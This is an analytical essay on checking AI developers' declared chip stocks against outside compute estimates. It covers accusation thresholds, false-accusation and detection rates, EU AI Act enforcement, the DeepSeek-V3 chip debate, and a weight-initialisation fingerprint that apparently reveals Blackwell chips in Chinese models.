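The developer chose the duration and the precision, and could raise utilisation by spending more time on its software. A company with few chips can train for longer, for example, but the interval is calculated as if all three values were drawn at random from those that other developers report.

The same problem arises when inspectors try to detect hidden computation from a data centre's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, distinguish two reasons why such a measurement can mislead. Random noise in the meter averages away if the inspector watches for long enough. The energy used per operation does not, because the operator can change it through the number format, the data and the chips' voltage. They therefore assign no probabilities to the energy per operation, and assume whatever values would help a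 cheat most. On A100s this leaves room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do at its declared precision. (The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.)

To test a declared chip count, an analyst can calculate the smallest stock that could have trained the model. An H100 running in FP8 at 50% utilisation delivers 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10²² FLOP over a full year, so a year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 320 chips. If the analyst's compute estimate was three times too high, 107 chips are enough.

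Shavit reached nearly the same number by a different method. He gives 314 H100s for a year-long run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips work at their full 16-bit peak. No run reaches that peak, but FP8 at 50% utilisation happens to be equally fast.

Under Shavit's scheme, a developer that cheats by using half as many chips for twice as long raises its chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Inspectors sample chips at regular intervals, so the developer has to get each chip past twice as many inspections. An analyst who has only the finished model can't rely on repeated inspections, and for that analyst every extra month of training lowers the number of chips the developer needed.

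The highest feasible utilisation and the longest feasible run are matters of judgement. The 50% utilisation is a little generous, since the best 8-bit benchmark on H100s in the earlier comparison reached 43%, which would give 370 chips instead of 320. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work and the hardware. Using 90% would give 180 chips, but they suggest using the best figure known for similar work on similar clusters, which is a much better guide. The one-year limit is softer, since a two-year run is physically possible and would halve the count.

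Setting every input to its most favourable value can also be unrealistic. The 1.16 that Kimpson and colleagues calculated requires several extremes at once, and possibly no real schedule of work can reach them all. A schedule they tested hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true maximum is between 0.41 and 1.16. Similarly, FP8 and high utilisation seldom occur together.

### Typical runs and economical runs

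The limit can be based on either a typical run or the feasible run with the fewest chips. The 95% limits in the first table are based on a typical run, with the duration, precision and utilisation that developers usually report.

| Error factor of compute | Limit for a typical run | Limit for the most economical run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 chips | 107 chips |
| 10 | 240 chips | 32 chips |
| 31 | 82 chips | 10 chips |

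The limits in the last column still have at least 95% confidence, because compute has a 5% chance of being lower than the analyst allowed for, and no choice the developer makes within the stated bounds can increase that chance.

Suppose a company declares 500 H100s, and the compute estimate has an error factor of 3. The typical-run limit excludes this declaration. But even if the compute estimate was exactly right, a company with very good engineers could have finished the training on 500 H100s in 234 days, using FP8 at 50% utilisation, without any hidden chips.

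The best argument for the economical limit is that developers who declare small stocks are atypical. The usual range of two to four months describes the most advanced models, whose developers mostly have chips to spare. A company that really has only 500 H100s and has still released a model of this size must have trained it for an unusually long time. To test whether the declaration is true, an analyst should ask how long an honest company with that stock would have taken, which can't be determined from the typical range.

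One reason to use the typical limit is that developers with few chips often train a smaller model. EngGPT2's developers had at most 512 A100s and used only 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in total. At that cluster's speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken more than ten years. Another reason is that long runs fall behind newer chips and methods. The economical limit also catches almost nobody, because a developer that used 2,815 H100s could declare only 110 of them and still be above it.

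Which limit to use depends on what the inspector wants to claim. If the declared stock is below the typical limit, the inspector can say that a developer working in the usual way would have needed more chips. That is a good reason to ask how the company trained the model, but the company can rebut an accusation by proving that it trained for ten months. If the stock is below the economical limit, a ten-month run no longer explains the shortfall. The inspector can then say that no run of a year or less, at the assumed speed, fits the declared stock, unless the compute estimate was too high by more than its error factor. This still doesn't prove that the company is hiding chips, because it may have rented some or started from someone else's model.

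A stock between the two limits, such as the 500 H100s, is what Baker and colleagues call an ambiguous finding. The mildest response they list is a request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the inspectors can investigate that company or site, using more resources than they could devote to every one. The prospect of this gives developers a reason to keep good records.

Those records can raise the economical limit considerably:

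| What the inspector has established | Fewest H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP | If compute was a third of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The run lasted at most a year | 320 | 107 |
| The run lasted at most six months | 640 | 210 |
| The run lasted at most 120 days | 980 | 325 |
| The run lasted at most 120 days and used BF16 | 1,800 | 600 |

The first three rows assume FP8 at 50% utilisation, and the last assumes 54%, the best 16-bit benchmark. Once the inspector has established two facts, the limit for the stronger claim is 600 chips (last row), close to the 700 for a typical run. The company with 500 H100s would fall below both limits. A regulator under the EU's AI Act could start by asking for the training time, which providers already have to document.

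Assuming high utilisation favours the developer in this test, but it works against the developer when inspectors already know how many chips there are and want an account of how they were used. In the check that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors divide the declared operations by an assumed speed and treat any remaining chip-hours as unexplained. In the original version of the example, with 35% utilisation in BF16, the developer used about 8 million chip-hours. If the inspectors assume 54%, they can explain only 5.2 million of these, and an honest developer appears to have spent 2.8 million chip-hours on undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding large overestimates of utilisation, or helping the developer reach the speed that the inspectors assume. Inspectors who run both checks on the same developer should therefore not use the same "conservative" utilisation figure in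 each.

### Confidence and the probability of a violation

For a declared stock of 500 H100s, the typical-run calculation gives a 2% probability that the run needed 500 chips or fewer. This does not imply a 98% probability that the declaration is false.

The 2% comes only from the estimates of compute, precision, utilisation and duration, but the declaration is evidence too. If companies of this kind nearly always tell the truth, a declaration of 500 chips is a good reason to think that the run needed unusually few chips for its compute or that the compute estimate is too high. To judge whether the company lied, the inspector has to combine the declaration with those estimates.

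A confidence level describes how often a method goes wrong. If the analyst's ranges are right, the 95% rule will wrongly exclude about one in twenty honest developers that declared exactly as many chips as their runs required, and a smaller share of honest developers with spare chips. These error rates are not the share of *excluded* developers that are honest, which also depends on how common false declarations are, as the next section works out.

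Two companies can therefore have the same confidence level and very different probabilities of having cheated. Suppose both declared 500 H100s and released similar models. One has delivery records that match its declaration and logs of an eight-month run. The other bought a large number of chips through an intermediary and will not say when its training began. The chip-count calculation is identical for both, but the second company is much more likely to have cheated.

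Baker and colleagues note that because no verification check works perfectly, an inspector can conclude only that a party is *probably* compliant, for example with 90% probability. To state such a figure, the inspector has to say what they assumed about the company before the test. The 95% limit doesn't require this, so it is easier to agree on in advance, but it doesn't give the probability that the company is compliant.

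### How many chips a declaration stands for

So far the declared stock has been a fixed number of H100s. Real stocks change over time and contain several types of chip, so the analyst has to work out how much computing the declared chips could have done during the run.

The formula for the required chip count gives an average over the whole run, but a declaration usually refers to one date. Suppose a company declares 100 H100s in January, receives 400 more at the start of July, and trains the example model from January to December. The January figure is below the economical limit of 107, but the company averaged 300 chips over the year, with 100 for the first half and 500 for the second, which is well above the limit. Because the economical limit allows for a year of training, checking a stock against it requires a year of stock history.

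A leading company's stock of chips can change a great deal in a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, but a stock that grew steadily by 4x per year would average 2.2 times its opening number over a year and only 1.2 times over an 85-day run. The date of the declaration therefore matters much less for short runs.

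Chips may also leave the stock after the training run. If a company trained a model on 1,000 H100s and then sold 600, a truthful declaration afterwards would list 400, and a careless analyst might wrongly rule it out. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would check serial numbers, partly to confirm that the owner has not secretly resold a chip. A later declaration can also understate the stock available for the run by omitting chips that failed and were scrapped afterwards, or overstate it by including chips that were already broken. The cautious course is to count every chip that the company may have had in working order during the run.

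An analyst comparing several types of chip needs a common unit, and many use the H100-equivalent, because counting chips alone can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, up from about 2.1 in the second.

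How much an A100 counts for relative to an H100 depends on precision. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's peak throughput in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 16% if the H100 runs in FP8, which the A100 does not support. The economical limit of 107 H100-equivalents assumes that the H100s run in FP8, so a declared stock of 50 H100s and 200 A100s counts as 82, and the estimate rules it out. At the 16-bit rate, the same stock would count as 113 and wrongly appear sufficient.

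Outside records can help show which chips a company had and when. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. The delivery dates would show which chips had arrived before a run began. Locations are harder to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. An analyst who does not know where a company's chips were cannot tell whether they could all have worked on one run, and has to assume that they could.

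The analyst can include any remaining uncertainty about the stock in the interval, like any other error. An error factor of 1.2 in the number of available chips raises the gap needed for exclusion in the first row of the table only from 4.0 to 4.1, while a factor of 2 raises it to 4.8. This works only if the analyst's count is as likely to be too low as too high. If a company is known to have been buying chips throughout the run, a count from the start of the run is certainly too low, and the analyst has to correct the count itself.

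## How often honest parties would be accused

An inspector who follows a rule like the 95% limit will sometimes accuse an honest developer and sometimes clear one that is hiding chips. Requiring a larger gap between the estimate and the declaration before making an accusation protects honest developers, but it also means the inspector will miss more violators.

### Honest developers

The inspector treats a discrepancy as a violation when the ratio of estimated required chips to declared stock exceeds the *accusation threshold*, k. With k = 3, the inspector accuses a developer that declared 1,000 H100s if the central estimate is above 3,000.

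Take an honest developer whose run needed its whole stock. The inspector accuses it only if the estimate is more than k times too high. Since the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the *false-accusation rate* is

1 − Φ(ln k / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. With a compute error factor of 3, σ is 0.850, so the natural logarithm of 3, 1.099, is 1.29 standard deviations. About 10% of the distribution lies above that point. The other two intervals in the example have σ = 1.495 and σ = 2.153.

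| Threshold | Compute factor 3 | Compute factor 10 | Compute factor 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 21% | 32% | 37% |
| k = 3 | 10% | 23% | 30% |
| k = 10 | 0.3% | 6% | 14% |

The 95% limits for a typical run correspond to thresholds of 4, 12 and 35, where the rate is 5% in each case.

These are the rates for developers with no chips to spare. If a developer holds s times as many chips as its run needed, the estimate has to be ks times too high before the inspector accuses it, so ks replaces k in the formula. At k = 3 this makes a large difference:

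| Share of the stock that the run needed | Compute factor 3 | Compute factor 10 | Compute factor 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10% | 23% | 30% |
| Half | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| A fifth | 0.07% | 3.5% | 10% |

Large companies also need chips to serve customers, so they would seldom face a false accusation if the compute estimate is accurate. The risk falls mostly on small companies that use all their chips for one training run.

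For some of those companies, even the top row of the table is too optimistic, because the formula assumes typical run lengths, number formats and utilisation. The honest company in the earlier example took 234 days to train the example model on 500 H100s. Even if the analyst has the compute exactly right, the central estimate is 2,815 chips, 5.6 times the company's stock. With a compute error factor of 3, the inspector would accuse this company 83% of the time at k = 3 and 19% at k = 10.

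### Violators

Now suppose that a developer's run needed v times its declared stock. The inspector accuses it if v times the error is greater than k, so the *detection rate* is

Φ(ln(v / k) / σ)

With a compute error factor of 3, this gives:

| The run needed | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the declared stock | 50% | 32% | 3% |
| 5 times | 86% | 73% | 21% |
| 10 times | 97% | 92% | 50% |
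| 20 times | 99.7% | 99% | 79% |

A violator whose true ratio equals the threshold has an even chance of escaping. At k = 10, a violator would have to have used 40 times its declared stock for the inspector to have a 95% chance of catching it.

A less accurate compute estimate can raise the detection rate, but the false-accusation rate rises much faster. At k = 10, the detection rate for fivefold violators rises from 21% with the best estimate to 32% with a compute factor of 10 and 37% with a factor of 31. A fivefold violator is about 60 times as likely to be accused as an honest developer with no spare chips when the estimate is best, but less than three times as likely when it is worst. An accusation based on the worst estimate is therefore only weak evidence of a violation.

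### How many accusations are true

Suppose an inspector screens 100 runs. Five of them needed five times the declared stock, and the other 95 belong to honest developers that used every chip. With a compute error factor of 3, the inspector can expect these results:

| | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Violators accused, out of 5 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Honest developers accused, out of 95 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of accusations that are true | 28% | 76% |

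At k = 3, the inspector catches most violators, but nearly three in four accusations are false. The inspector accuses only 10% of honest developers, but honest developers outnumber violators nineteen to one. People often overlook this effect, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are, and nobody has a record from which to estimate that.

| Violators among 100 runs | Accusations true at k = 3 | Accusations true at k = 10 |
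|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 38% |
| 5 | 28% | 76% |
| 20 | 65% | 94% |

A larger share of accusations would be true if honest developers had spare chips. If the 95 honest runs needed only half of their developers' chips, 69% of the accusations at k = 3 would be true, instead of 28%. A worse compute estimate would lower that share. With an error factor of 10, only 22% of accusations at k = 10 would be true, and with a factor of 31, only 12%.

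Passing the test at k = 10 is only weak evidence that a developer is honest. About 4% of the runs that pass belong to violators, compared with 5% of all runs. At k = 3, the share falls to 1.6%.

The 76% is also less reliable than the 28%, because it depends on how often very large errors occur, which nobody has measured. If the error in the chip count has the heavier tails of a t-distribution for four measurements, with the same 90% interval, the false-accusation rate at k = 3 changes only from 10% to 8%. At k = 10, it rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the share of accusations that are true falls from 76% to 36%. An inspector who uses k = 10 therefore can't be confident that fewer than one honest developer in 300 will be accused.

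### Screening many models

A small false-accusation rate adds up over many runs. If the errors are independent and the rate for one run is p, the chance of at least one false accusation among m honest runs is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With a compute factor of 3 and no spare chips:

| Honest runs screened | At least one false accusation, k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 64% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29% |

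The inspector would need a threshold of about 16 to keep the chance of any false accusation among 100 honest runs at 5%, and would then catch only 8% of fivefold violators.

The number of runs to screen is uncertain. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 across those dates. If every developer were honest and had no spare chips, the inspector could expect between 2 and 200 false accusations at k = 3, and between 0 and 7 at k = 10.

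Errors in the estimates for one company's models are correlated. Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, in the comments under backslashN's post, applied the same assumptions about profit margins and hardware efficiency to the whole family, so one wrong assumption would affect every model in it. Nesov also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic often continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again. If so, ten releases may share a few large runs, and ten accusations against one company could all come from a single mistake.

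If the errors are at least partly independent, an inspector can judge a company more accurately by averaging its results than by judging each model separately. Suppose a company has released four models and the inspector averages the logarithms of the four ratios. If the errors are independent, averaging halves σ. The false-accusation rate at k = 3 drops from 10% to 0.5%, and the detection rate for a company that used five times its declared stock in every run rises from 73% to 89%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rates are 5% and 78%.

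### What a bias does

Averaging does not remove a bias. If estimates are typically b times too high, the inspector who intends to use a threshold of k is really using k / b, and the false-accusation rate becomes

1 − Φ(ln(k / b) / σ)

A twofold upward bias raises the false accusation rate from 0.3% to 3% at k = 10, and from 10% to 32% at k = 3. In the example with five violators among 100 runs, the share of accusations that are true at k = 10 falls from 76% to 47%, even though the bias also makes violators easier to catch.

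Errors of this size occur, as when Nesov halved the chip count for the Opus 4 models after Kaplan's disclosure. Assuming the wrong precision could cause a larger error on newer hardware. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, instead of the usual two. If an analyst wrongly assumed BF16 for a run on those chips, that mistake alone could inflate the count enough to cross k = 3.

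The sixfold overestimate from a year-old benchmark curve would do more harm. With a compute factor of 10, which is more realistic for such an estimate than 3, the inspector would accuse 37% of honest developers with no spare chips at k = 10. The problem may get worse, because analysts' curves would go out of date sooner if capabilities improved faster. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects this to happen as AI systems take over more research into training methods, even if training runs do not grow much.

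Screening more models helps only if the bias is smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of k = 3, averaging over many models eventually clears an honest company that used all its chips if the bias is twofold, but makes a false accusation almost certain if the bias is sixfold.

An inspector who suspects a twofold bias but cannot correct it could double the threshold from 10 to 20. This restores the false-accusation rate of 0.3% if the bias is real. If there is no bias, the detection rate for fivefold violators drops from 21% to 5%.

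### Published tolerances

No regulator has published a threshold for making accusations based on outside estimates of chip counts. The closest published figures are about what providers report about their own models.

Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap between a provider's own two estimates of its compute as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates agree much more closely than that. In 23 cases where developers had disclosed enough to apply both estimation methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4. If 90% of honest pairs are within a factor of 2 and the errors are log-normal, a tenfold gap would occur by chance about once in 20 million pairs. The exact figure is unreliable that far into the tail of the distribution, but an honest provider would almost never be accused under this test.

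Honest developers face a much higher risk of false accusation under the same factor-of-ten tolerance when one of the figures compared is an outsider's chip estimate. The false-accusation rate is then 0.3% to 14%, so the tolerance has to be recalculated for each kind of comparison.

A tenfold threshold may be too generous for a provider's own reports. Erben and colleagues also propose using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure, and this average stays close to the lower estimate. Suppose a provider used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reports a correct estimate from its hardware, but a false one of 0.4 × 10²⁵ from parameters and data. The gap is only fivefold, so it does not count as evidence of non-compliance. But the harmonic mean is 0.67 × 10²⁵, so the model appears to be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If a provider understates both figures by the same factor, there is no gap.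 Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reported figures would not detect fraud.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a much smaller margin, 30%, for a provider's own estimate. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used just over 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. The Commission allows this because precise estimates can be hard to make, for example before training is complete, and it expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

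The 30% is the margin of error allowed to a provider, which can calculate from its own logs. It would be a very poor accusation threshold for an outsider, because at k = 1.3 the inspector would accuse between 38% and 45% of honest developers that used all their chips.

Two honest figures can also differ because they follow different counting rules. For example, the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, but an outsider's estimate from benchmark scores may include much of it. Erben and colleagues, unlike the Commission, recommend leaving out the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data if the data could be reused for other models. An inspector needs to settle which rules apply before treating a difference as suspicious.

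### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A lower threshold is worth having if missing a violator does more harm than accusing an honest developer. Let A be the cost of a false accusation, M the cost of a missed violation, and q the share of runs that are violations. The average cost per run is

(1 − q) × A × (false-accusation rate) + q × M × (1 − detection rate)

At the best threshold, raising k slightly saves exactly as much in false accusations as it costs in missed violations. For violators that use v times their declared stock, this gives

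ln k = ½ ln v + (σ² / ln v) × ln[(1 − q)A / (qM)]

With fivefold violators making up 5% of runs, the best thresholds are:

| Cost of a missed violation, compared with a false accusation | Best k, compute factor 3 | Best k, compute factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 24 | 3,300 |
| The same | 8 | 130 |
| Ten times | 3 | 5.5 |

Setting the threshold at 130 or 3,300 amounts to never accusing anyone based on this estimate. Even with a compute factor of 3, the test helps little if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad. Never accusing anyone would produce 5 mistakes per 100 runs, and the best threshold reduces that only to 4.2. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false accusation, the test is much more useful, reducing the weighted total from 50 to 23.

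Nobody can calculate A and M precisely, but the table shows what a choice of k implies. An inspector who accuses at k = 3 is treating one missed violator as about as bad as ten false accusations. That may be reasonable if the hidden chips could train a dangerous model, but it is harder to defend if the accusation could lead a state to leave an agreement, or if false alarms are so frequent that everybody starts to ignore the inspector.

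Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute has made some people more worried about missed violations. backslashN argues that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, or may be already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guesses that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the best current methods.

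The inspector also has to decide whether to use one k for every model or to fix the false-accusation rate and let k vary. A single k exposes honest developers to more risk when outsiders know little about their models. With a fixed rate of 5%, every honest developer that used its whole stock faces the same risk, but violators are harder to catch when outsiders know little about their models. The inspector would catch 60% of fivefold violators with a compute factor of 3, 28% with a factor of 10, and 18% with a factor of 31. A violator could therefore cut its risk of being caught by more than two thirds by publishing nothing about its model. Honest developers often keep the same facts secret for commercial reasons, so the inspector cannot treat secrecy as proof of guilt.

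### Asking before accusing

An inspector can use two thresholds. If the ratio is above the lower one, the inspector requests information. The inspector makes an accusation only if the ratio is still above the higher one after taking the answers into account.

EU law already allows such steps. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, require measures such as recalling it from the market, and impose fines. The guidelines promise a "staged, and proportionate approach". According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its August 2026 requests "Simple request for information" and sent additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk. Erben and colleagues propose a similar approach for outside estimates. If a model performs unusually well for its reported compute, the regulator would investigate further but not treat the result as proof.

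Suppose the inspector asks for records when the ratio is above 3. The records establish the run's duration, precision and utilisation, so the only remaining error is the factor-of-3 error in the compute estimate. The inspector then recalculates the ratio and accuses the developer if it is above 5. The two steps are not independent, because the compute error is the same in both calculations, and the rates below allow for that. As before, 5 of the 100 developers are fivefold violators.

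| Rule | Honest developers accused | Fivefold violators accused | Accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse above 3 | 10% | 73% | 28% |
| Accuse above 10 | 0.3% | 21% | 76% |
| Ask above 3, accuse above 5 | 0.7% | 48% | 78% |

The two-stage rule catches more than twice as many violators as a single threshold of 10, and the accusations it leads to are about as reliable. It would mean about 13 requests per 100 runs, nine of them to honest developers.

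The honest company with 500 H100s benefits most. It would probably receive a request, but its logs would show a 234-day run in FP8 at 50% utilisation. Recalculating with those figures would lower the ratio from 5.6 to about 1. The inspector would then accuse the company only if the compute estimate was more than five times too high, which happens less than 1% of the time.

All this assumes that the records are genuine. If a violator can convincingly claim that its run took twice as long as it did, its chance of being caught drops from 48% to 15%, so the inspector needs a way to check the answers. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect much of the relevant data for billing, although the regulator's legal right to see it is unclear and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Employees may also know how long a run lasted, and the AI Office has opened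 a whistleblower channel.

Staff time limits how low the first threshold can be. At k = 2, the inspector would send about 24 requests per 100 runs instead of 13, or about 40 with a compute factor of 31. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, who have other work besides checking compute. A unit of that size could not closely examine every unusual ratio if there are hundreds of models above the threshold.

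### When violators know the threshold

Violators can use a published threshold to work out how much they can hide. With k = 10 and a compute factor of 3, a developer that declared 1,000 H100s and trained on 2,500 would face only a 5% chance of an accusation, and might accept that risk.

A violator's uncertainty about the analyst's estimate is only a partial safeguard. If the analyst's method is public too, the developer can apply it to its own model before release and estimate the ratio the analyst will get. It can then withhold a token count, or delay the release until a long training run looks plausible.

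Keeping the threshold secret would make such planning harder, but honest developers would no longer know what records they need to keep. An inspector could also choose the threshold after seeing the result. With a ratio of 5.6, a threshold of 5 leads to an accusation and a threshold of 6 does not, so an accused state would have good reason to suspect that someone had chosen the threshold to justify the accusation. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and fix their false-alarm rates in advance.

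A better reply is to investigate some runs below the accusation threshold too. If the inspector also asks for records whenever the ratio is above 3, the developer that used 2.5 times its declared stock has a 42% chance of being asked. The inspector can also audit randomly chosen runs, whatever their ratio, so that a developer cannot calculate before release whether its run will be chosen. Auditing a tenth of the runs that would otherwise escape accusation would raise that developer's risk of being accused from 5% to about 15%, if an audit always uncovers the hidden chips.

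Repeated violations also raise the risk of being accused. At k = 10, a developer that uses five times its declared stock has a 21% chance of being accused for each run. Over five runs, the chance of at least one accusation rises to 69% if the errors are independent, and rises less if they are shared. The risk does not grow for a developer that trains one model on hidden chips and then stops.

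## Published chip-count estimates: DeepSeek-V3 and the Blackwell reports

Outsiders have argued in public about how many AI chips Chinese companies have and which types. One argument concerned DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Another began in November 2026, when a researcher reported that six Chinese models carried traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

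### DeepSeek-V3: one run and a whole fleet

DeepSeek published nearly everything the formula needs. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also disclosed that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak throughput in BF16 and FP8. Dividing the hours by the number of chips gives about 57 days. In that time the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at their BF16 peak, so utilisation was about 33%. (DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, and against that format's peak the figure is 17%.)

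The 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed imply that each chip delivered 327 trillion FLOP per second. That speed is believable, since it is 11% less than the 368 trillion that Nvidia's engineers later reached with the same model on H100s. The run would have taken 2.5 million chip-hours at Nvidia's speed, so the disclosed hours were enough to do the work. They could still be incomplete. If the true utilisation had been 20%, the run would have taken 4.6 million chip-hours, and a report of 2.79 million would still have looked normal.

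In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it.

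DeepSeek could have trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips while having a fleet of 50,000, so both figures can be right. A fleet that size provides 68 million chip-hours in 57 days, of which DeepSeek-V3 would have used 4%. The rest could have been used to serve users, run experiments or do work for the hedge fund. DeepSeek said its $5.6 million cost figure, which is the training chip-hours priced at $2 each, left out earlier research and experiments.

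Suppose DeepSeek had declared 2,048 H800s and nothing else. An analyst who knew the parameters and tokens but nothing about the hardware could scale down the running example to get a central estimate of about 925 chips. With compute practically known, the error factor is 2.4 and the interval runs from 390 to 2,200. The true number is near the top of that interval, mostly because the run was short and FP8 did not double the speed. The central estimate is less than half the declared stock, and it would have to be nearly seven times as large to cross an accusation threshold of three times that stock.

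The compute estimate therefore gave no grounds for accusing DeepSeek. It also gave no grounds for dismissing Wang's claim, because a company can own more chips than a training run required. An analyst who relied on benchmark scores instead might have come close to a false accusation. A year-old curve can produce a sixfold overestimate, which would have put the count at about 5,600 chips, or 2.7 times the declared stock.

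The more serious part of Wang's claim was the type of chip. The United States had barred the H100 from export to China since 2022, while Chinese companies could buy H800s legally until October 2023. A compute estimate can't be used to tell the two apart, because both chips do the same arithmetic at the same peak speed.

### How starting values identify a chip

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examines the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform and finds no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, looked for that information in model weights. He published the results in November 2026 as the group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

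Every parameter needs a starting value before training begins. The training software sets these values with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by one initial number, the *seed*. An engineer who uses the same seed, software and type of chip will get the same starting values.

The type of chip matters because a GPU divides the work among many parallel threads. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, fixed by the seed, and places them at regular intervals along the list of parameters. If one thread's sequence begins 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, those numbers go in positions 1, 5 and 9 when there are four threads, and in positions 1, 6 and 11 when there are five. Someone who recovers enough of the original values and finds the right seed can therefore work out how many threads there were.

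The number of threads follows from the chip's design. PyTorch, the software in question, uses 2,048 threads for each *streaming multiprocessor* (SM), one of the processing units inside an Nvidia chip. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts:

| Chip | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
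| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values, but a few stay almost the same. A model's vocabulary can include tokens that never occur in its training data, and training barely changes the parameters reserved for them. Many other parameters keep a weak statistical relationship with their starting values. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, chose the one that best reproduced these traces for each model, and then tested it on weights the search had not used.

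Of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the 148-SM layout. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the 152-SM layout. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, so there may be only five separate pretraining runs.

### How strong the identification is

Anyone who tries 6 trillion combinations will find some that fit well by accident. Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, or 8 standard deviations above the average for unrelated numbers. This is slightly cautious, since a normal distribution gives about 7.3. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Those values rule out coincidence, but not the possibility that some other hardware or procedure produced the same pattern.

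DePue therefore ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since a method that was wrong for one model in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. One of the 24 was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has a 152-SM pattern. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of its training.

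Tests on real chips are more convincing. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that ordinary PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting parameters with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

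The order of releases fits too. Moonshot's models match Hopper chips up to Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Blackwell from K3 in July. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, from August, matches Hopper, and Ling-3.1-flash, from October, matches Blackwell. The newest readable models from five other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, still match Hopper. If the method generally produced Blackwell matches for Chinese models, these models would probably match Blackwell too.

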